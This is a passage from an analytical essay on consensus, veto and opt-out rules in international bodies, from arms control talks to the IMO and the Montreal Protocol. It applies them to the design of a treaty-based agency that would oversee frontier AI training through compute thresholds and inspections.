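The manoeuvre took three weeks, but it depended on more than two years of negotiation that had already satisfied the nuclear powers. It also could not make India sign. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the treaty is still not in force because several states, including India, have not joined it. The vote did achieve something, since neither the United States nor China announced another nuclear explosion in the following 29 years. But both had accepted the text before the vote, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat a text they opposed.

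### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its parties discussed them informally from 2014 and set up an expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that the campaign Stop Killer Robots called shockingly weak. In 2023 they asked the group for elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

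The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025) said that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a dispute over one paragraph kept all the others provisional. Support for moving to negotiations grew anyway. Forty-two states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and more than 70 did a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement, but the group later adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

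A review conference of the convention's parties in November had to decide whether to negotiate. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported beforehand that diplomats expected Russia to contest the right of observers such as the EU to speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign's count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number of parties at 128. If all 98 were parties, they made up 77 per cent of the membership, well above two thirds.

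Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the last days.

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
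| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made nearly all the concessions because it could not threaten to call a vote if Russia and the United States refused. Russia's delegation reportedly said it lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

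States now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and showed the process could still work. In five years, the mandate's wording has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument".

### Who decides that there is no consensus?

Parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. The review that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and wanted the document to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The 2022 review failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia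 nuclear plant, and the 2015 review failed when the United States rejected a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

No state formally objected in 2026. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, never put the text forward because "I realized there was not consensus". A chair who does this spares opponents the public objection that is supposed to discourage blocking.

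The treaty's review conferences can decide by a two-thirds vote after a 48-hour delay if efforts at consensus fail, but the parties avoid doing so. The possibility of a vote mattered in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. The treaty let a majority decide, and more than 100 states had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension. The opponents knew they would lose a vote, and the conference adopted the extension without one.

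The UN climate conferences have no such fallback. Their members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, conference president Murat Kurum presented a third draft of the main political text, the Antalya Pact, on 22 November. After objections from the floor, he declared that the members had not adopted it, according to Xinhua's *COP31 fails to reach consensus on Antalya Pact* (2026).

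Fossil fuels were the main obstacle, although *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also mentions a dispute over climate science. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and the failure depended just as much on the countries that refused to accept that wording.

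The conference adopted decisions on adaptation, technology and climate finance. Unlike the experts on autonomous weapons, its members could adopt what they had agreed on while leaving other issues unresolved. But they again failed to agree on how to take decisions, and that item moves automatically to the next conference.

Chairs of climate talks have sometimes overridden objections. In 2010 the Mexican president of the Cancún conference declared its agreements adopted over Bolivia's objection. Two years later, in Doha, the Qatari president overrode Russia, which retaliated in 2013 by helping to hold up a negotiating body's agenda for an entire two-week session. The treaty for an AI agency would need to define what counts as an objection. Otherwise, its chair would have to guess when a large state would tolerate being overruled.

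### Treaties made elsewhere

Supporters of a treaty can take it to another forum when negotiations are blocked. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for this approach to autonomous weapons. The table lists the main precedents.

| Treaty | How it passed | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | General Assembly, 158–3 | Signed only | Signed only | Ratified, but withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
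| Landmines, 1997 | Separate talks begun by Canada | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate talks begun by Norway | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Arms trade, 2013 | General Assembly, 154–3 | Signed, then disowned it in 2019 | Joined in 2020 | Outside |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | UN conference, 122–1 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed only to restrict anti-personnel landmines. Canada then invited states to negotiate a ban, in talks where they could decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and left when it did not get them. A total of 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997.

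The treaty influenced even some states that did not join. The United States produced no anti-personnel mines for at least 20 years afterwards, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But the absence of the major military powers weakened the members' commitment. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty the same year. A working paper for that treaty's review (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) also reports slower accessions and continued use of the weapons.

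Leaving a forum can also make it harder to reach a compromise there later. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China were ready to accept a weaker agreement that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, used the consensus rule to block the agreement because they feared it would legitimise newer munitions.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, went to the General Assembly after consensus failed. The United States had made consensus a condition for taking part in the talks, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block the finished text in March 2013. The Assembly adopted it five days later, with 23 abstentions. It entered into force on 24 December 2014, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). A state's vote on a treaty is a poor guide to whether it will join. China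 abstained on this one but joined seven years later, while the United States voted in favour and never ratified it.

Getting around the consensus rule in these ways would have far greater drawbacks for AI. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever its neighbours do. The United States and China host about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a limit on frontier training that neither accepted would leave most of the danger in place. A treaty among other countries could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets.

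### How one member emptied a court

Consensus can also disable an organisation that already works. The seven-member Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes, and each appointment to it required a consensus of all WTO members. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members needed to hear a case, and the last member's term ended in November 2020.

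WTO rulings take effect unless every member opposes them, so a losing state normally cannot block one. But the WTO's appeals body has no judges, so a losing state can block a ruling by appealing it. The EU, China and others set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

An AI agency that appointed its director-general or chief inspectors by consensus would be open to the same tactic. A state could hinder inspections by rejecting each candidate to lead them, without openly opposing the inspections themselves. The treaty could let officials stay in office until a successor is appointed, or let a supermajority fill the post after, say, 90 days.

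### Do powerful states keep what they accept?

Defenders of consensus argue that it keeps powerful states in the negotiations and produces agreements they honor. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports this argument. The Conference on Disarmament agreed on it by consensus in 1992, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Russia reported destroying the last of its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States did so in 2023. However, Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy.

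The ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted by consensus under the conventional weapons convention in 1995, is a closer parallel to AI because it came before armies had used the technology widely. All three powers joined, and none has openly fielded such a weapon since. But the ban was narrow, and armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas frontier AI could bring much larger military and economic gains.

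Keeping powerful states in a forum is worth less if they use their membership to prevent negotiations. They have stayed in the Conference on Disarmament, but it has not produced a treaty in 30 years. The consensus rule alone does not explain that failure, since it was also in force when the Conference agreed on the chemical weapons ban. At that time, the Cold War had just ended, and Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Agreement between the powers seems to have mattered more than the procedure.

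### Which deadlocks would a vote have ended?

A vote can usefully end a deadlock only if the majority can carry out the decision without the objector. By that test, the consensus rule caused the failure on the arms trade, since three states blocked what more than 150 were willing to do. The WTO impasse is similar, because judges could hear cases whether or not Washington approved of them. The United States might then have ignored their rulings or left, but the other members would still have received final judgments in their disputes.

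The failure of the 2026 nuclear review came mostly from real disagreement. Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation, told the newspaper Kommersant that sharp and sometimes irreconcilable differences had emerged within weeks. Although Russia has its own reasons to blame the dispute on others, the clash over Iran supports his account. A two-thirds vote could have produced a document with or without the disputed sentence, but either Iran or the United States would have rejected it. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that these conferences should stop focusing on regional issues, which would address the cause more directly than a new voting rule.

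Both causes held back talks on autonomous weapons. Without the consensus rule, the majority could probably have voted to start negotiations on a binding protocol. But protocols bind only the states that accept them, and no vote could have made Russia or the United States join. The majority would have had a treaty sooner, but without those two countries.

For an AI agency, the distinction is between decisions that the staff can carry out and decisions that an AI power must obey. The other members could appoint officials, set an agenda or publish test results over one state's objection. Seeking consensus first and then voting, as WAICO does, would suit such decisions if the treaty set a deadline for reaching consensus. If the United States refused to halt a training run on its own territory, a vote would settle the agency's position but would not stop the run.

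## Should the United States and China have vetoes, and what role would the Security Council play?

No agency could halt a training run inside the United States or China without that government's cooperation. The main argument for giving the two countries vetoes is that they would probably refuse to join otherwise, and an agency without them would leave out about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute.

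The founders of the UN accepted a similar bargain in 1945. Smaller states objected to vetoes for the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show them that without the veto there would be no Charter. All five have stayed in the UN, but this is only modest evidence that the veto kept them in, because nearly every state without one has stayed too. A veto may also prevent dangerous confrontations. Without it, a majority could order a nuclear-armed state to shut its data centres, and if the state refused, the majority would have to back down or try to force it to comply.

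The objection to a veto is that it shields the states that most need restraint. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that deplored the invasion and had the support of 11 of the 15 members. In an AI agency, the two veto holders, the United States and China, would host most of the training runs that the agency was meant to control. Other governments might then see little reason to open their own data centres to inspectors.

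### The dispute over punishment in 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control nuclear materials and plants. He insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union, which could expect the United States and its allies to outvote it, refused to give up its veto. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

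The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections under the Baruch Plan as well as the veto, since the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned before inspections began and the United States wanted inspections first. But Dean Acheson, whose committee had done the preparatory work for the plan, thought that the demand for punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly lead the Soviet Union to reject it. The same may be true of a demand for punishment in an AI treaty. If China broke the treaty, other states could stop trading with it whether or not the agency had voted to punish it.

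### What Washington and Beijing have said

A veto might not be enough to bring in the United States today, because its government objects to global governance of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI (Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered partnerships among free-market economies instead (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September 2026 Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold (2026), *White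 House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*).

Chinese officials have asked for global governance of AI, preferably through the UN. In 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). In April 2026, a Chinese envoy called the UN the main channel for AI governance (Xinhua, *Envoy: China supports UN as main channel for global AI governance*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China did not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

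China has given up little by taking this position so far, because neither of the UN's AI bodies can bind it and it has a veto in the Security Council. At the Council's September meeting, Ambassador Fu Cong asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but he also defended each state's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive blocs, according to Yicai. China's general support for UN oversight does not mean it has agreed to inspections in Chinese data centres.

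In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American developers had to keep their lead over China. Either government could have refused any of these agreements, so a small council in which each had a veto would be closer to how they deal with each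 other now than an agency run by majority vote.

### A council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, to set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the director-general and approve inspections of suspected sites. Every positive decision would need consensus. A separate technical body would run the agency's daily work and propose changes to the rules. Each Council member could veto that body's decisions, including any decision to keep an emergency change beyond 30 days.

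The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. A veto would therefore restrict training in some cases and weaken enforcement in others. China could refuse to approve a run of this size in India, and it could also block an inspection of a suspected site in China.

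Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this design. No agreement could work without both countries, so its decision-making should reflect their power. A small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. Because loosening the ban would need both members' consent, short-term political pressure in one country could not weaken it. They compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight, since the Board has 35 members and no vetoes.

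Other states would have reason to object. They would have no vote on limits that applied to their own developers, and the Council could amend the treaty without their ratification. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore what they said. If they stayed out, members would deny them AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. India complained in 1956 that industrial countries would dominate the IAEA's Board, and that complaint would apply more strongly here. Taiwan probably could not join. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

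The draft's provisions on force would probably worry excluded states even more. A member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but could find it unjustified only by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, it could therefore veto a finding that the attack was unjustified. The draft bases this power to attack partly on self-defence under the UN Charter, although many governments and lawyers reject pre-emptive attacks on threats that are not imminent.

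These objections matter because the plan needs other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. They expect most states to join because of the two countries' influence, the offer of security and access to AI infrastructure, or, if necessary, sanctions. Only Council members would pay for the regular budget, which might make joining slightly more attractive to other states.

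The Council could also admit more members, but each would add another veto. If members voted at random, one in four proposals would pass with two members, one in eight with three, and one in 32 with five.

### Vetoes in the council of five

Small states could instead have votes without vetoes. Suppose that each member of the earlier council of five has one vote and a proposal needs three votes, including those of A (the United States) and B (China). Seven coalitions can win, each consisting of A, B and at least one other member. A and B are critical to all seven. Each of the others is critical only when it alone joins A and B. The critical votes add up to 17, so A and B each have 7/17 of the power on the Banzhaf index.

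| Rule | Winning coalitions | Power to act | A | B | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, no vetoes | 16 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three votes, veto for A only | 11 | 0.34 | 47.8% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Three votes, vetoes for A and B | 7 | 0.22 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 5.9% |
| A and B decide alone | 8 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If A and B already have vetoes, giving the other members votes barely increases deadlock. A and B alone can no longer pass a proposal, but every other winning coalition still wins. The small members gain little, though. The probability that C's vote decides the outcome is 0.0625, compared with 0.375 under majority rule without vetoes. A's probability rises only from 0.375 to 0.44, so the vetoes take far more influence from the small members than they add to the large ones. If A and B always oppose each other, nothing passes under either rule that gives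 both a veto.

### Which decisions need a veto?

The case for giving the United States and China a veto is strongest for amendments, because an amendment changes the terms on which they joined. The United States can already block IMF amendments through its share of the votes, and changes to the UN Charter need ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. Such a veto does not always prevent reform. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only China (then represented by the government in Taiwan) voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. An AI treaty should still keep compute thresholds out of text that is this hard to amend.

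A veto over inspections would do the most damage, because it would let the United States or China keep inspectors out legally. Without a veto, either country could still turn inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. In their draft AI treaty, however, the accused could block the inspection if it sat on the Council. Any accused member could also reject the proposed inspectors.

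The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China gather their own intelligence and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both. But satellites cannot show what a chip is computing, and Scher and colleagues themselves think reliable checks need physical access. Both countries would reasonably fear espionage by inspectors. The draft also limits what inspectors can see and remove, which would address that fear more directly than a veto.

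Findings of non-compliance do not stop a training run, so the AI powers might tolerate losing a vote on them. Russia, for example, stayed in the IAEA after the Board criticised its actions in Ukraine. A veto over findings can suppress evidence that other governments need. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention then voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's staff identify those responsible. Moving the decision to a body without vetoes kept the investigations going, though it did not lead to punishment by the Security Council.

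Sanctions are the hardest case because the United States and China would have the most to lose from them, and a majority could do little if either refused to comply. A treaty could give the two countries vetoes over amendments and collective sanctions, but not over inspections or findings. This would protect most of what they could realistically defend anyway, and other states could still impose their own trade restrictions once the agency had published a finding. The United States might still reject this arrangement because it would expose American companies to inspections that the government opposed.

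### How the Security Council would decide

An AI agency could avoid voting on sanctions by sending serious cases to the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the Council's September 2026 meeting that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's 15 members one vote. All decisions need nine votes, and any permanent member can block a non-procedural decision by voting no. Abstentions do not count as vetoes. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions about its peaceful settlement, but not from decisions about sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

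If all Security Council members voted yes or no at random, a non-procedural proposal would pass in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, or 2.6 per cent. Each permanent member would have 16.7 per cent of the voting power and each elected member 1.7 per cent. In practice, the Council adopts most of the resolutions it votes on, partly because sponsors negotiate first and often withhold proposals that a permanent member would veto.

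The IAEA uses this route. When its Board finds that a state has broken its inspection obligations, the Board reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board itself can do little more than withdraw technical help, ask for the return of materials and seek to suspend the state's membership rights. The table shows what followed the referrals of North Korea, Iran and Syria.

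| State | IAEA referral | Security Council response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1993, again in 2003 | No sanctions until 2006, after its first nuclear test; Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022 | It kept its nuclear weapons |
| Iran | 2006 | Sanctions from December 2006, lifted under a 2015 agreement and restored in 2025 | It accepted limits in 2015, but the agreement later collapsed |
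| Syria | 2011 | None | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

Iran is the strongest example in favor of referral, because the sanctions probably helped bring about the 2015 agreement, but even those came ten months after the referral. North Korea's first sanctions came 13 years after its first referral, although negotiations with the United States filled much of that time. A developer could finish a dangerous training run long before the Council acted on either timetable.

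The Security Council imposed sanctions only when none of its permanent members was determined to protect the accused country. Russia and China had voted at the IAEA against referring Syria to the Council, where both had vetoes. An AI agency would have the same problem with countries close to a permanent member. For example, if it reported a Gulf state for hiding an American-owned data centre, the United States could block sanctions.

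### Five vetoes instead of two

Relying on the Council would also give Britain, France and Russia vetoes over AI enforcement, although none of them is a leading AI power. If each permanent member had a 10 per cent chance of vetoing a measure, independently of the others, the measure would have an 81 per cent chance of avoiding a veto when only the United States and China held one, and a 59 per cent chance when all five members did.

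Russia seems the most likely of the three to use its veto. It wants each state to choose its own AI controls, and it could demand concessions on something unrelated, such as sanctions over Ukraine, in return for its vote. Some Russian experts also doubt that an AI agency could work. Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban would be technically almost impossible, though he was not speaking for the government.

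The permanent members have shown little unity on AI. Four Council members issued a joint statement on the risks of AI on 31 December 2025, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, but France was the only permanent member among them. The permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes, and any of the five permanent members could block a change to it.

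An AI agency could keep the Security Council as a last resort and use sanctions that do not need the Council's approval. Members could agree in the treaty to stop selling chips to any state the agency found in serious breach. This would pressure countries that import chips, but would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them. Military action would still need the Council's authorisation unless it qualified as self-defence.

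### Weaker vetoes

One way to soften a veto is to suspend it when its holder is accused of breaking the treaty. Suppose B is accused and is certain to vote no. If B has a veto, a finding against it fails under all 16 combinations of the other four members' votes. If B cannot vote and a finding needs three of the other four, including A, it passes under four of the 16. But if D and E depend on A for chips and always vote with it, A can convict B on its own, which would give China good reason to reject the rule.

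The League of Nations tried excluding the accused state's vote. In 1933 its Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report condemning Japan's occupation of Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, which did not count under the rules, and then left the League. An AI treaty would also have to define who is a party to a dispute. If a Chinese company trained a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, all three governments could be parties.

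A veto could instead expire after a fixed period, by which time members might trust the agency more. The European Economic Community was due to replace unanimity with weighted majority votes on several subjects in 1966. France objected to this and to a proposal on farm funding, and boycotted ministers' meetings for seven months. It returned after a compromise that in practice let governments block decisions affecting their very important interests for most of the next two decades. The United States or China could similarly threaten to leave an AI agency as its veto neared expiry, and either country would probably be harder to replace than France.

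The 2015 agreement with Iran allowed a veto to restore sanctions instead of blocking them. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so the sanctions returned in September without a veto. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, which limited their effect.

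The United States and China might accept automatic penalties of this kind for a narrow list of offences both already opposed. At the September 2026 meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua. Both governments would consent when they signed the treaty, and neither could withdraw that consent alone during a crisis.

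Other reforms leave the veto in place but make it more embarrassing to use. A 2022 rule requires the UN General Assembly to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days, and the Assembly invites the state that cast it to explain why. Russia and the United States have both continued to use their vetoes since then. An AI agency could require a written explanation and publish the inspectors' evidence with it, unless the evidence would help others build dangerous systems. This might discourage a veto on weak grounds, but probably not one that protected a decisive lead in AI.

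The General Assembly can also act when a veto blocks the Council. Under a 1950 resolution, it can recommend collective measures, including force, but it cannot order states to take them. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and sent peacekeepers. Both countries withdrew within weeks, largely because the United States put financial pressure on them. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw. The United States or China would be more likely to ignore an Assembly vote over AI, as Russia did, than to comply, since neither depends on another country as much as Britain depended on the United States in 1956.

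## Is a state bound by a decision it voted against?

A state is usually not bound by a decision it voted against. In treaty law, a state has to obey only the rules it has accepted, so a vote to adopt a new rule generally doesn't bind a state until its government consents, most often by ratifying the text. The International Maritime Organization's guide *Conventions* describes adoption as only the first stage of a long process.

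Even states that supported a rule may never ratify it. In 2005 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed by consensus to amend their agreement on intellectual property so that poor countries could import patented medicines more easily. The amendment took effect in 2017, but only for members that had ratified it. According to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023), Côte d'Ivoire applies the new text while neighbouring Ghana applies the old one, and the full membership has never ratified any new agreement or amendment.

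An AI agency could not keep a compute threshold up to date at that pace. Some organisations can change technical rules without ratification, though most of them let dissenting states opt out.

### Reporting a difference

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) makes it easiest for dissenting states to opt out. Its 36-member Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states can set a rule for 193. The rule takes effect after about three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. But a state that "finds it impracticable to comply" can keep its own practice if it notifies ICAO, and each state judges for itself what is impracticable. When the Council amends an existing standard, states have 60 days to report that they will not follow the change.

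In practice the Council allows more time. It adopted an amendment on aerodromes on 7 March 2022, according to ICAO (2025). Members had until July to disapprove and until October to report differences, and the new standard applied from 3 November.

By 2024, 188 states, nearly all of ICAO's members, had used this opt-out by reporting differences through its electronic system. The reports are often incomplete. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. Eighty per cent had difficulty identifying significant differences and publishing them for pilots and airlines.

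These gaps do limited damage because other states can protect themselves. An aircraft that falls short of an international airworthiness standard must carry a note of the defect on its certificate and may enter another country only with that country's permission.

### A deadline for saying no

Under the World Health Organization's constitution, new regulations bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations by a deadline. This rule applies to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks.

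The WHO's members adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and its director-general formally notified governments on 19 September. Governments then had ten months, until 19 July 2025, to respond. Britain used that time for a domestic review, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect two months after the deadline. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs ratification (South Centre, 2025).

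The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July, one day before the deadline. It had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had stayed silent, according to the US health department's statement *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). Italy also rejected them (9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*), as did a few others, but the great majority of the 196 parties accepted them.

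The health department justified the rejection by claiming the WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns. Experts called this "entirely untrue" in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025), a FactCheck.org article. A government can opt out without a good reason, so a member of an AI agency could opt out of a rule it had misdescribed.

### When silence counts as consent

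The IMO also gives objectors a way to block a rule for everyone. Its 1960 safety convention had required two thirds of the parties to accept each amendment. The parties adopted amendments in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

The 1974 convention reversed the default with a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which most technical amendments take effect unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Parties normally have two years to object, though the IMO can shorten this to one. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, even if too few others object to block it, but other countries can still apply the rule to its ships in their ports.

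Routine changes attract little opposition. The IMO's convention on pollution from ships has almost the same thresholds, and nobody objected to the *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V*, in force from 2005, or the *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*, in force from 2008. Two minor amendments are a small sample, but *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, says that tacit acceptance has been the norm for 50 years.

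The scheme to charge ships for their emissions was much more contentious. In October 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO expected this change to delay the scheme well beyond 2027, if it took effect at all. Members never voted on the proposal because they postponed the decision on the scheme for a year.

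IMO members did not vote on the scheme in 2026 either. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said on 4 December that forcing a decision that damaged unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members will instead negotiate over a new text that could take effect in 2029. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the new text as weaker than the original, although most members backed the original. Tacit acceptance speeds up a rule only after members adopt it, so opponents of a costly rule have a strong reason to try to block its adoption.

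### Limits with no opt-out

The *Montreal Protocol* has the strongest of these procedures. Its parties can tighten the limits on any ozone-damaging chemical that the treaty already controls. They must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and it needs a double majority to pass if it is contested. The decision is "binding on all Parties" (Article 2(9)(d), quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*), and a party that voted against it has no right to opt out. It normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it.

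The parties to the Montreal Protocol have made such adjustments seven times. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought forward the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. These adjustments took effect in September 1993, according to the UN handbook on the protocol.

But the parties add new chemicals through amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. At the same Copenhagen meeting, they also adopted an amendment that added chemicals such as the pesticide methyl bromide, but China did not ratify it until 2003. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate.

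The distinction probably exists because a state joining the protocol knows which of its industries the treaty covers and that their limits may tighten. If a vote could add any chemical, joining would give other governments power over industries the state had never agreed to regulate.

A state also needs national law to enforce an international duty. In 1990 the US Congress instructed the country's environmental regulator to speed up the national phase-out whenever the protocol's schedule became stricter. Without a similar law on AI, the US government could be bound by the agency's decision to lower a compute threshold but lack the power to impose the new threshold on companies.

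### Lowering a compute threshold

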